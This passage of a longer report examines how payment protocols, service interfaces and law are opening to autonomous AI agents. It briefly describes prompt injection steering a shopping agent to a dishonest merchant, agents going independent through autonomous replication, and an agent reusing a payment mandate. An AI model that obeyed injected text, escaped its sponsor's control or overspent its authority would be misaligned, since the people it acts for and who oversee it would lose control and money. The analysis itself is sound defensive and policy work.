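# Forecasting when payments, online services and company law become directly usable by autonomous software agents

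## What has to change before software agents can use the economy directly

A software agent is an AI system that uses software to carry out multi-step tasks, including spending money, with little or no human input at each step. In 2026 people use agents to shop, to write and publish programs, and in a few experiments to run small businesses. Banks, web designers and legislatures developed card payments, online accounts and company law much earlier, on the assumption that a person would be using them. To buy something, an agent therefore usually has to borrow a human's account or work through screens designed for people.

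According to Google, which developed AP2, an open protocol for payments by agents, existing payment protocols assume that a human deals directly with a trusted interface, such as a shop's website or a payment provider's app. Authentication, authorisation and liability all rest on that assumption. When an agent buys instead, the shop has no ready proof that the buyer authorised this particular purchase or that the agent understood the request, and it is unclear who bears the loss if the agent got it wrong. Payment firms have also put much effort into stopping bots from passing as customers, as the trade outlet PYMNTS noted in *AI Agents Become the Next Payments Customer* (2026), and now have to recognise the bots that have permission to buy.

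### One errand, step by step

Suppose a small firm tells an agent to produce a weekly forecast of freight prices. The agent needs a dataset, a server to run on, and a one-year contract with a supplier of shipping records.

An agent can fill in the card form on the dataset seller's website if the firm has given it the firm's card details. It may first have to pass a bot check, which can be a puzzle or a hidden test of the browser. trycap.dev, which makes one of these checks, tells visitors that verification will fail in a browser controlled by automation software. The games company Blizzard's help page *Stuck on Human Verification* lists "Only humans are allowed to create Battle.net Accounts" as one of the error messages.

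Many sellers also offer an API (application programming interface), a set of commands that one program can send to another without using a screen. But an API usually requires a key, which comes with an account. A person has to open that account on the website, where the bot check still applies.

Renting the server raises the same problem, but software already has a way to do it. Cloudflare (2026), which hosts websites and applications, announced on 30 April 2026 that agents could open accounts with it, start paid subscriptions, register web addresses and obtain the key they need to publish a program. The agent queries a catalogue of services. The payments company Stripe, where the agent's user has already signed in, then confirms the user's identity, and Cloudflare opens an account in the user's name. Stripe also sends a payment token instead of the card number and by default caps spending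 at $100 a month per provider. A human must still accept Cloudflare's terms of service, and a user who already has a Cloudflare account must also approve the agent's access to it.

The contract needs a signature, and US law already lets software agents help form contracts. Under the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* chapter, in force since October 2000, nobody can void a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

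If the agent is to sell its forecasts and keep the proceeds in a bank, the hardest step is opening the account. Banks must first check the customer's identity, a process known as KYC ("know your customer"). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer identification program requirements for banks* requires a US bank to obtain a name, an address, an identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth, and to form a reasonable belief that it knows the customer's true identity. A person can show a passport and a company can show its articles of incorporation, but an agent has neither document.

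An agent has already done something close to this errand. In April 2026, Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests agents with real money, put an agent running on Google's Gemini in charge of a Stockholm café. Brooks (2026), in *The barista is human*, reported for the Associated Press that the agent arranged contracts for electricity and internet, secured permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers. So an agent can complete many of these steps, but this one acted for a company that already existed and went through whatever forms and mailboxes the other side used.

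### Three layers, and what counts as native use

The obstacles fall into three layers: payments, which move money; interfaces, which let an agent get into a service and give it commands; and legal standing, which covers who owns things, makes promises and answers for them in court.

The layers can change at different speeds, as payments show. A stablecoin is a digital token on a blockchain (a shared public ledger), designed to keep the value of a currency, usually the US dollar. Anyone with the cryptographic key to a wallet can spend the stablecoins in it, and software can hold a key. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, points out that an agent cannot simply become a counterparty in conventional finance, because account opening, know-your-customer (KYC) checks and the allocation of liability are obstacles. Blockchains already provide the technical means, but Gong does not think this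 makes them any safer. Having a wallet also does not give an agent legal standing. *The Agent Economy* (2026) notes that agents without a sponsoring legal entity cannot enter binding agreements, and that even an agent placed inside a company still depends on human directors or beneficiaries. The company form most often discussed for this purpose is the LLC (limited liability company), a flexible US form whose members set most of its internal rules by agreement. Whether an LLC could serve as a legal wrapper, an entity through which an agent holds property and makes contracts, depends on statute and is treated separately.

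A system is *natively usable* when an agent can use it through a route made for software, without needing a human at the moment of use or pretending to be a person. Two familiar arrangements are similar enough to be mistaken for native use.

An agent can already buy things by using its owner's card in a browser, but the seller sees a human customer, and the method works only until the site's bot check improves or the bank queries the charge. Using a corporate card is a milder version of this. When Andon Labs had another agent, Luna, set up a shop in San Francisco for under $100,000, the agent spent on the company's credit card, according to SFist (2026). Such purchases are weak evidence that payment systems have opened to agents, though they are good evidence that people want agents to buy things.

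The other case is an ordinary company program that calls an API, such as a retailer's stock system that reorders from a wholesaler every night. It uses a route made for software, with nobody at the keyboard and no deception. But staff chose the wholesaler, signed the contract, obtained the key and decided what the program may order. An agent makes some of those choices itself, and native use means that it can buy from a seller with whom nobody has made prior arrangements. Gong counts even a simple script as part of agent finance if it can move assets. That definition suits a financial supervisor concerned with the movement of money, but it is too broad for dating a change, since trading bots worked on blockchains well before language models did.

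A purchase can count as native use if a human sets the conditions in advance and leaves, for example after telling an agent to buy certain shoes once the price drops below $100. It does not count if the human is present to approve the final cart. AP2 distinguishes between these two kinds of purchase. For a new customer, Cloudflare's route would qualify except that a human must click to accept the terms of service.

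### Delegated and independent agents

A delegated agent acts for an identifiable person or firm that is accountable for it, while an independent agent has no such person or firm. The café and shop agents are both delegated. Luna hired two full-time workers in San Francisco, but their legal employer is Andon Labs, as Fortune (2026) reported.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two ways an agent can become independent. Someone can build it to act on its own behalf, or it can outlive or lose the person it worked for. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines the deliberate case and ranks agents by how little they depend on a sponsor. At the first level, a human supplies the accounts, computing and means of payment. At the second, the agent's expected revenue covers its running costs, but it still depends on a particular host or on an account that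 someone had to verify their identity to open. Closing that account stops the agent however much money it holds. This vulnerability goes away only once the agent can rent new machines and copy itself onto them (autonomous replication). Qu and colleagues call this a near-term possibility but acknowledge limited evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions.

An agent could also become independent by accident. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), an openly speculative paper, describes a scenario in which the owner dies or loses the keys, but the wallet keeps paying and the program keeps running. Nothing on the blockchain marks the change. If that is right, no one can tell from payment records alone how many independent agents exist.

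Delegated and independent agents therefore need separate forecasts, and progress for one can set the other back. The openings described so far rely on identifying a responsible person. Stripe vouches for a user, and the signature statute attributes the agent's act to the person it binds. *How to Count AIs* (2026) calls this link between an agent's acts and a human principal "thin identity" and compares its regulatory function to that of know-your-customer (KYC) checks in banking. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes building the link into a registry. An agent acting on its own behalf could not register, and one that lost its principal would lose its authority when its credential expired. Every system under the scheme would then refuse it. As such a scheme worked better for delegated agents, independent agents would be able to use fewer services.

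Some legal scholarship, however, considers giving AIs legal status of their own. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that treating an AI as property with an owner, or as a ward with a guardian, fails when no human sponsor can be found, and treats this as a reason to give the AI some default legal status. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) considers both making a registered human accountable for everything the agent does and giving the agent legal personhood like a corporation's, so that it could sue and be sued. *AI Identity* (April 2026) found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents. That seems a fair description for independent agents, but it overstates the gap for delegated agents, because existing doctrine still traces liability to a principal.

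### Friction, planned and unplanned

Friction is any cost, delay or identity check that a system built for people imposes on an agent, whether or not it was meant as a safeguard. In *Levels of Friction*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a scale that runs from things that happen by default, through things that are legal but annoying, to things that are illegal and finally impossible. Small moves along this scale can change behaviour a great deal. His main example is American sports betting, where participation rose sharply once betting went from available to effortless.

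Know-your-customer (KYC) checks create friction by design. According to the regulation's sample customer notice, their purpose is to help the government fight money laundering and the funding of terrorism. Card forms create friction by accident, because they were designed for a person reading digits off a plastic card. Bot checks are harder to classify. They exist to stop mass sign-ups by software, but they also block agents acting for paying customers, perhaps unintentionally.

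Unplanned friction can be useful, which Mowshowitz calls being "load-bearing". Applying for a job used to be tedious enough that an employer could read the applications that came in. In software hiring, the public application portal stopped working once AI removed that tedium. The Stockholm café is a smaller example. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026), the agent applied for its outdoor seating permit through a police website that did not require BankID, the Swedish electronic identity. It attached its own sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision. Until recently, the effort of filling in the form probably kept most such applications away. Willison objected that such experiments take time from people who never agreed to take part.

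The origin of a friction matters to forecasters because it affects how the friction ends. Some company will replace the card form as soon as it can make money by doing so. An identity rule stays until a regulator changes it or someone finds another way to serve the same purpose, as Stripe does when it vouches for a user who is new to Cloudflare.

### Turning "when" into a forecast

The question of when agents will be able to use the economy becomes checkable when we divide it into four stages. A practice is *permitted* when the rules allow it, *working* when an agent can do it from start to finish, *common* when it makes up a tenth of the relevant activity, and *default* when it makes up half. Each stage needs an observation that would show whether it has been reached.

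| | Payments | Interfaces to services | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permitted** | Law and published network rules let software start a payment on authority the payer gave earlier | Providers' terms of service let agents open and use accounts | A statute or court gives effect to contracts that agents conclude; for independent agents, a statute lets an entity exist with no human in charge |
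| **Working** | An agent pays a seller it has never dealt with, nobody approves at checkout, and the money arrives | An agent goes from no account to a running service without a human step | Both sides perform such a contract, or a court enforces it; for independent agents, the entity also holds property and others can sue it |
| **Common** | A tenth of online purchases happen this way | A tenth of new business accounts open this way | Agents conclude a tenth of new contracts in some ordinary category, such as software licences |
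| **Default** | Half of online purchases | Half of new business accounts | Half of new contracts in that category |

A capability should count as "working" only when outsiders can reproduce it at will, so a single laboratory demonstration is not enough. The law can also permit an activity long before people take it up. For delegated agents, the legal column reached its first stage in the United States in October 2000, when hardly anyone had an agent to use.

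The last two rows depend heavily on whether the tenth is measured by transactions, value, users or sellers. Suppose that in a data market, people make 1,000 purchases a day at $50 each and agents make 1,000 a day at five cents each. Agents account for half of all transactions, so by that measure the practice is already the default. By value, they account for $50 of the $50,050 spent, or 0.1 percent, and if that share doubled every year it would take between six and seven years to reach a tenth. If all the agents belong to five of the market's 800 customers, and three of its 40 sellers accept them, the share is 0.6 percent by users and 7.5 percent by sellers.

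Estimates of when AI arrives in British finance could differ by years depending on whether they count firms or uses. Gong cites a 2024 report by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulators, in which 75 percent of the firms surveyed already used AI. Of the AI uses those firms reported, 55 percent involved some automated decision-making, and only a small share were fully autonomous.

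The right denominator depends on who is asking. A card network cares about transaction value, and a hosting company cares about the number of requests. For someone worried about a harmful agent, the number of sellers matters most, and even a tenth of them is far more than the agent needs, because one host willing to rent it a server would be enough.

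## How agents pay: what the technical specifications provide

A payment specification sets out the messages that a buyer, a seller and the firms between them exchange to make a payment. It is good evidence of what an agent could do where both sides have adopted it, but not of how many buyers and sellers have done so. Some of the specifications below are still drafts.

The specifications address two different problems. x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol let software pay for a single web request, often with a cent or less, without opening an account. AP2, the checkout protocols and the card networks' schemes let an agent spend a known person's money at a shop and leave proof that the person agreed.

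### Paying for one web request with x402

x402, a protocol that began at the crypto exchange Coinbase, uses the HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required". The code is almost as old as 404, which servers return when a page does not exist, but for decades hardly any website used it.

Suppose the agent that is forecasting freight prices wants one day of port data, and the seller charges a cent. Under version 2 of the x402 specification, the purchase runs like this:

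1. The agent requests the data, as any program would request a web page.
2. The server replies with code 402 and machine-readable terms: the amount, the token, the blockchain, the seller's wallet address and a time limit. The specification's own example asks for 10,000 units of USDC, a dollar stablecoin. That comes to one cent, and the buyer has 60 seconds to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorisation with the private key of its wallet. The authorisation names the payer, the recipient, the amount and the period in which it is valid (65 seconds in the example). It also contains a random number that stops anyone from using it twice.
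4. The agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached. The server passes this to a *facilitator*, a service that deals with the blockchain on the seller's behalf. The facilitator checks the signature, the payer's balance, the amount, the dates and the match with the seller's terms, then simulates the transfer to see whether it would succeed.
5. The facilitator submits the transfer. It also pays the network fee, called gas, as Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, so the agent needs no currency except the stablecoin.
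6. The server sends the data with a receipt that identifies the transaction.

Polygon is one of the blockchains that support x402. According to its developer guide, *How it works*, the exchange takes two round trips and requires "no signup, API key, or contract". So a person no longer has to open an account for the agent.

The seller does not have to trust the facilitator with money. Cloudflare's developer documentation describes the facilitator as an optional service that holds no funds and only broadcasts what the client has signed. If the facilitator changed the amount or the recipient, the signature would no longer match the payment.

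The buyer has to trust the seller. As Polygon describes it, the server settles the payment before it delivers, so an agent that receives an error page or worthless data has already paid. A server could instead deliver once the facilitator has verified the authorisation, but the buyer could then empty the wallet before the transfer went through. The specification defines no refund message or dispute step for either case. This matters little for a one-cent purchase, but a $5,000 payment would use the same messages.

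The seller sees the payer's wallet address but not who is buying, so a bank's purchasing agent and an agent that nobody controls would send identical messages. Sellers can add a wallet-based login, which the specification suggests using to give verified users a discount. The specification leaves budgets and spending limits to whoever builds the client.

The seller can be just as anonymous, since it needs only an address to receive money. It can list its service in a catalogue that agents search through software. An agent could therefore earn and spend through x402 without either side having a bank account. Outside the protocol, Circle, which issues USDC, can still block an address from sending or receiving the token, but blocking does not reverse earlier transfers.

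x402 now has backing well beyond the crypto industry. Its governing body, the x402 Foundation, launched on 14 July 2026, according to BIIA's *x402 Foundation Launches Under Linux Foundation With 40 Members* (2026). The Linux Foundation, which hosts it, names Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Stripe and Google among the members and wants the protocol to support cards as well as stablecoins. The specification leaves room for this by accepting ordinary currency codes and suggesting identifiers for American and European bank transfers. The payment methods it works out in detail, though, are all token transfers on blockchains.

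### Why cards cannot carry a one-cent payment

Most of the fee on a small card payment is fixed. A common list price for a small US merchant taking cards online is 2.9 percent of the sale plus 30 cents. On a one-cent sale, the merchant would owe just over 30 cents, about thirty times what it charged. The fee would equal the price on a sale of about 31 cents and would fall to a tenth of the price at about $4.23.

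BIIA attributes the long disuse of code 402 to card minimums and says that advertising was used instead. The micropayment companies of the 1990s tried to get around these minimums but failed. The x402 project also criticizes high minimums and percentage fees in its introduction.

The cost of a blockchain transfer does not depend on the amount, and on some networks it is very low. Ling and colleagues estimate that 136.7 million x402 settlements on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, would cost about $355,583 in gas to reproduce, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. Many of those settlements were not real purchases, but they cost the same to process. At that rate a one-cent sale is worth making, but the gas for a call priced at a tenth of a cent would cost more than twice the price. Someone has to pay for the facilitator's gas even if the agent is not charged for it.

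Developers have reduced the number of blockchain transfers needed for the smallest payments. The x402 documentation describes a batch method in which the buyer deposits money once in an escrow contract and signs a voucher for each request, and the seller redeems the vouchers together. Circle's Nanopayments service collects signed authorisations and settles the net balances in bulk, paying gas once per batch.

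A card merchant can batch too. If it bills 500 one-cent calls as a single $5 charge, the fee is about 45 cents, or 9 percent. But it then has to give the buyer credit or take a deposit, which requires an account for every buyer, and an agent usually cannot open one alone. An escrow contract allows batching for a buyer who has no account with the seller.

### A delegated purchase under AP2

AP2 is designed for the opposite case, in which a known person owns the money and the shop and the bank need proof of that person's consent.

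AP2's current version is 0.2, according to an August 2026 copy of its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. Google announced the protocol in September 2025. The original roadmap covered purchases that a user approves on the spot and postponed support for those made in the user's absence. Version 0.2 added that support when Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) dates the announcement of the donation to 28 April 2026. Older accounts describe "Cart" and "Intent" Mandates, names that AP2 no longer uses.

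A mandate is a signed, machine-readable record of what the user has authorised the agent to buy. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, and a Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the firms that handle it. Either can be *open*, listing conditions for a future purchase, or *closed*, approving one particular purchase.

In the documentation's worked example, a user asks an agent to buy a pair of limited-edition women's trainers, size 9, at $199. The agent first turns the request into conditions that specify the product, the quantity and the merchant. It cannot sign them on the user's behalf. A *trusted surface*, which is an interface that must not contain a language model, displays the conditions, confirms the user's identity, for example with a fingerprint, and signs them. The user can then leave. The open mandates include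 the agent's public key, so only an agent with the matching private key can use them. In the example, the Checkout Mandate expires after an hour.

When the agent has filled its basket, the merchant sends a signed checkout listing the product, price and returns policy. The agent then signs a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate with its own key. Both contain a hash (a short code computed from the contents) of the merchant's checkout, so nobody can later attach the approval to a different basket.

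The payment goes through a *credential provider*, the wallet or bank that keeps the user's card details. The provider checks the purchase against the payment conditions, consults the card network if necessary, and gives the agent a token to use in place of the card number. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandates to the merchant. The merchant recomputes the hash and checks that the basket meets the user's conditions, while its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The agent then receives signed receipts, and the credential provider receives one for the payment.

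Afterwards the merchant can show that the basket met conditions the user had approved, and the bank's side can show that the amount and payee were within the limits. To protect privacy, the agent reveals to each party only the conditions that party has to check, so seeing everything the user approved requires both mandates. For example, a bank that approves $199 for a shoe shop need not know which shoes the user wanted.

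The specification warns that "the Agent itself is a potential attacker", so all the checks must run in ordinary code, never in a language model. One safeguard still depends on the shopping agent obeying a rule not to present an open mandate a second time unless the first attempt failed. An agent that broke this rule could try to buy the trainers from two shops, and each would see a valid mandate. The credential provider is probably the only party that could notice, because both payments need a token from it.

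A bigger limitation is that people's requests are often vaguer than the conditions AP2 can express. Version 0.2 defines only two conditions for a basket, the permitted merchants and the permitted products, and it identifies products by catalogue number. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The agent would have to translate "close to the main stage" into a list of ticket numbers, or developers would have to define a new type of condition. AP2 defines more conditions for the payment, which can set a price range, a total budget, approved payees or a schedule such as once a month for a year. A user with an open-ended task, such as finding the best freight dataset, will probably sign a strict budget and very loose terms about what to buy.

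If a merchant is unsure that the basket meets an absent user's needs, it can reject the conditions as unresolved and require the user to return and approve the purchase. Every verifier also has to decide whose signatures to trust. Version 0.2 accepts the user's own credential or the signature of an agent provider on a trusted list. The first version expected companies to compile such lists by hand in the short term, which would favour agents from large, familiar developers.

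AP2 does not move money itself. Its sample code includes an unattended purchase by card and another through x402, so a stablecoin payment can come with a signed mandate.

### The other protocols and the card networks

Stripe and Tempo, a company that runs a blockchain for payments, published the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) on 18 March 2026. According to API Evangelist's *Machine Payments Protocol (MPP)*, the server issues a challenge with code 402, the client repeats the request with a payment credential, and the server returns the resource with a receipt. This sequence is nearly the same as x402's, but MPP is less tied to a particular means of payment. MPP's *Frequently asked questions* lists stablecoins, cards and Lightning (a network for small bitcoin payments) as already in production. An agent paying by card needs no stablecoin wallet, but the merchant pays card fees. Stripe and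 Tempo have submitted MPP as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many of the internet's standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and submission does not imply endorsement.

Bloomberg's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) called x402 one of at least two competing standards. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) argued that the standards form a stack and that merchants should not wait for a single winner. Both descriptions are partly right. x402 and MPP, both of which Stripe has backed, do the same job, while AP2 does a different job and can run on top of x402.

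Two checkout protocols handle the shop's side, including the basket, the delivery details and the order. The 25 August 2026 version of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google supports, offers AP2's mandates as a checkout extension (UCP, *AP2 Mandates*, 2026). OpenAI and Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025. Under ACP, the shop receives a payment token limited to one seller and a maximum amount. In OpenAI's original design, the user confirmed each purchase in ChatGPT. OpenAI has since ended Instant Checkout, the service for which it created ACP, but other companies can still use the protocol.

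Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay both replace the card number with a token tied to an agent, so that the network and the card's issuer can recognise the agent's purchases and apply the cardholder's limits. Both companies were still adding to these schemes in late 2026. Mastercard introduced new trust services in September, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Deploys New Risk Insights to Support Agentic Payments* (2026). Visa released a new version of Visa CLI, a wallet for agents, in November, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026).

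Common rules for agent payments by card are less advanced than these products. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, has published only a draft framework for agent payments and asked for comments. The FIDO Alliance announced that the working group that inherited AP2 has chairs from Mastercard and Visa. The card networks will therefore have a large influence on how AP2 develops.

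| | Who vouches for the agent | Must a human approve? | How money settles | How a payment is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x402** | Nobody; the seller sees a wallet address | No | Stablecoin transfer on a blockchain | Only if the seller sends the money back |
| **MPP** | The card's issuer for a card; nobody for a bare wallet | Not for each payment | Stablecoin, card or Lightning | Chargeback for cards; otherwise a refund from the seller |
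| **AP2** | The user's signature or a trusted agent provider | Yes: the final basket, or conditions in advance | Through the chosen payment method | Under that method's rules, with mandates as evidence |
| **UCP** | The platform running the agent; with AP2, also the user's signature | At checkout, or in advance with AP2 | Through a payment method the shop accepts | Under that method's rules or the shop's returns policy |
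| **ACP** | The platform running the agent and the firm issuing the token | Yes, at checkout in OpenAI's design | Usually by card, through the shop's processor | Chargeback or a refund from the shop |
| **Visa and Mastercard schemes** | The network and the card's issuer | When adding the card and setting limits, and sometimes again at purchase | Over the card network | Chargeback |

### Who bears the loss when an agent gets it wrong

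If an agent buys $199 trainers that its user never wanted, AP2 does not determine who bears the loss. The protocol lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant, the payment network and the payment processor among the parties that could be responsible. Its stated aim is to supply evidence that helps payment networks assign responsibility. The specification does not cover how disputes are resolved.

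The usual remedy for a disputed card payment is a chargeback, in which the buyer's bank takes the money back from the seller's side. The buyer needs a recognised reason, typically that someone else used the card, or that the goods never came or were not as described. These reasons rest on the assumption that a person chose the goods and knows whether they made the purchase.

US consumer law makes a similar assumption. It limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but defines this as use by another *person* who had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder gained nothing. The debit card rules generally don't treat a payment as unauthorised if it was made by someone to whom the consumer gave the card or login, until the consumer tells the bank to stop that person's payments. It is unclear whether software counts as a person under these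 rules, and the owner of a shopping agent gave it access on purpose.

The first case is an honest mistake that stays within the user's conditions. A user who wears size 8 approves a list that includes size 9, and the agent buys the 9. The shop delivers what the agent ordered, and the user authorised the agent, so none of the usual chargeback reasons applies. The user has to rely on the shop's returns policy.

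Responsibility is clearer under AP2 if the agent breaks the conditions, because the merchant should have rejected the basket. Most purchases, however, have no mandate. At a conference of The Clearing House, a bank-owned American payments company, panellists discussed how a bank could check what a shopper had delegated. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) noted that the bank may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

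Deception is harder to prevent. In an attack called prompt injection, hidden text on a web page could persuade an agent to order from a dishonest shop. If the user had approved only a budget, every AP2 check would pass, because the mandate would be genuine, the agent's key correct and the price within the limit. A list of permitted merchants would have prevented the purchase. If the goods never arrived, a cardholder could still request a chargeback, but an agent that had paid through x402 could not.

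Merchants face the reverse problem when a customer who wanted the goods blames the agent. PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 the e-commerce company Shopify said it now gives its merchants more evidence for contesting chargebacks on agent orders. Merchants normally bear the loss from online card fraud, but the card's issuer usually bears it if the issuer has confirmed the cardholder's identity through a check such as 3-D Secure. AP2 allows such checks, but a person has to complete them. A merchant selling to an agent while the cardholder is asleep may therefore have to either forgo the sale or accept the risk of fraud.

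Several groups are trying to improve the evidence. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), EMVCo's draft would let merchants, banks and networks see what the consumer authorised, information they do not routinely share today. Mastercard has given the FIDO Alliance a framework called Verifiable Intent. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 standardises how a user delegates, while Verifiable Intent standardises how that consent serves as evidence. The Legal Context Protocol, another standard, logs the terms an agent accepts and halts riskier choices until a person approves them. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) gives the example of a consumer who, by asking for a holiday under $3,000, has approved a budget but not every choice the agent makes within it.

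Better records will settle disputes about what happened, but not about who should pay for a mistake that everyone agrees the agent made. One bank could treat a signed $3,000 budget as proof that the consumer accepted the agent's judgement, while another could treat it only as proof of a spending limit. The card networks could resolve this fastest because they write the dispute rules that bind banks and merchants, and can change them without a new statute. Until they do, a cautious merchant can protect itself by asking for a human at checkout, even where the software does not require one.

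### Which stage each scheme has reached

x402 has taken payments by delegated agents to the *working* stage. An agent with a funded wallet can pay a seller it has never dealt with while nobody approves the purchase, and outsiders can repeat this with public software. Since the payment takes the place of an account and a key, x402 also opens part of the interface layer, though only at sellers that have adopted it.

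Independent agents can use x402 in the same way, because payment doesn't require identifying who controls the wallet. Getting their first stablecoins is harder. They can earn them or receive them as a gift, but exchanges that sell stablecoins for dollars generally carry out KYC checks. MPP is also *working* for delegated agents. Independent agents can use it only with payment methods that don't require an identified account holder, which rules out cards.

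AP2 is at the *permitted* stage for delegated agents. Since April 2026 it has had a published standard for buying in the user's absence, and developers can run the sample purchases. To count as *working*, it would also need real merchants that accept mandates from unfamiliar agents without requiring the user to return. The card networks' schemes are also at least *permitted*, because card rules have long let merchants charge a stored card for a subscription the customer agreed to earlier. UCP and ACP let delegated agents reach the shop's checkout, but a purchase the user confirms on the spot does not count as native use.

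Independent agents cannot properly use AP2, ACP or the card schemes, because these all depend on a person's consent or card. UCP lets the shop choose the payment method, but it also assumes that a platform is responsible for the agent. An independent agent could use a stolen or borrowed identity, but it would then be pretending to act on someone's behalf.

A mandate records a human's consent. It gives an agent no more legal standing than a wallet does, and it does not allow the agent to own what it has bought or to sue a seller who fails to deliver.

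## How agents reach services: interfaces, identification and refusal

The ability to pay is of little use if the seller's system does not accept the agent's instructions. An agent can send them through a machine interface, such as an API, or through the website the seller built for people.

### Two ways in

Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, shows how an agent can reach a service through its website. The browser includes an optional agent called the Assistant. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) explained for a US appeals court that when a user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers then send back instructions for navigating the site.

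Each round of this takes time and gives the model another chance to misread a button or miss a pop-up. If an agent handles each screen of a 15-screen purchase correctly 98 percent of the time and cannot recover from mistakes, it will complete about 74 percent of its purchases. A redesign of the site can also confuse an agent that managed well the day before. A machine interface could take the same order as a single message with labelled fields for the product, quantity and address.

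The two routes also differ in what the seller has agreed to. A company that builds a machine interface wants software to use it, at least on the company's terms. Many website owners forbid automated use in their terms of service and run bot checks to enforce the ban. Agents use websites anyway because far more businesses have a website than a machine interface.

### What MCP and A2A standardise

Companies offered APIs long before there were agents, but every API has its own commands, so a developer had to write a separate connector for each service. Connecting 20 kinds of agent to 500 services could take 10,000 connectors. With a common format, each agent and each service needs only one implementation, for a total of 520.

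The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic launched in November 2024, is the most widely used common format. A service that supports it runs an MCP server, which gives the agent a list of tools with a plain-language description of each and the inputs it needs. Suppose the agent forecasting freight prices finds a tool for port delays on a data supplier's server. Without the fields for version and identification, its call would look like this:

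```
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_port_delays",
    "arguments": { "port": "Rotterdam", "date": "2026-12-01" }
  }
}
```

The server looks up the figure and returns it, perhaps as an average wait of 19 hours. No programmer had to code this supplier's commands into the agent.

MCP leaves each service to decide who may call it. A server that holds private data usually sends the user to a login page, where a person connects the agent to an existing account. The agent can work alone only after this has been done.

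Agent2Agent (A2A) is for dealings between two agents, each of which may need to plan, ask questions or take hours over a job. An agent publishes a "card" listing its skills and address. The freight agent could ask a supplier's agent for a quote on a year of shipping records, answer its question about volume, and collect the quote later. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports that A2A reached version 1.0 in April 2026 and that more than 150 organisations support it. Support can mean anything from a finished product to a logo on a web page, so that number is weak evidence of use.

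### How much of this anyone uses

MCP's backers most often quote the number of downloads of its software development kits, the packages programmers use to build with it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put these at more than 400 million a month in July. *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they had passed 700 million a month by late November, up from roughly 90 million a year earlier. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems often download the same package again each time they rebuild a program. But an eightfold rise in a year is hard to explain without a large rise in use.

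Counts of actual calls would be better evidence, and a few exist. MCP calls from ChatGPT users more than doubled in August 2026 and reached 98 times their January level, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). The foundation, which looks after MCP, did not give the January number, so the growth could have started from a very small base.

An independent count shows that use is spread unevenly. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* (2026) listed 78,140 MCP servers on 5 December 2026. Only about a third of them (24,806) named a package whose downloads AgentMarketIndex could measure. Those packages had 99 million installs in 30 days, and ten listings accounted for 64 million. Outside the top 200, the average was about 600 installs a month. The other two-thirds of the list may still be in use, since a company can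 host a server that users don't have to download. No MCP registry publishes usage, and an install count does not show that a server works, so the number of working servers is unknown.

The closest thing to a test of whether listed services work is Dey and Viradecha's early 2026 audit of Agentverse, a platform that the company Fetch.ai built for agents. Its documentation then described about 204 endpoints, the addresses to which a program sends particular commands. Only 29 worked fully with the standard access key. Another 15 needed other proof or extra inputs; the mailbox commands, for example, require an agent to show that it controls its own key. Many of the rest returned "not found", often because Fetch.ai had documented them before putting them into service.

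The audit also listed 62 missing capabilities in eight categories, including memory, security and ways for agents to do business with each other. Some are wish-list items for 2030 rather than faults, and one fast-changing platform cannot represent all the others. Still, Agentverse has more than 36,000 registered agents, and Dey and Viradecha consider it among the most complete platforms of its kind, so the audit is a reason not to count documented commands as usable ones.

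The large AI companies do not seem to regard the protocol question as settled. On 22 November 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported that rivals were working together on protocols to let their agents communicate with each other. They already have a forum for this work in the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which had 305 member organisations by October, less than a year after its launch. An agreement would make it cheaper for willing businesses to admit agents, but it would not give agents access to businesses that want to keep them out.

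### What a signature proves about the agent's owner

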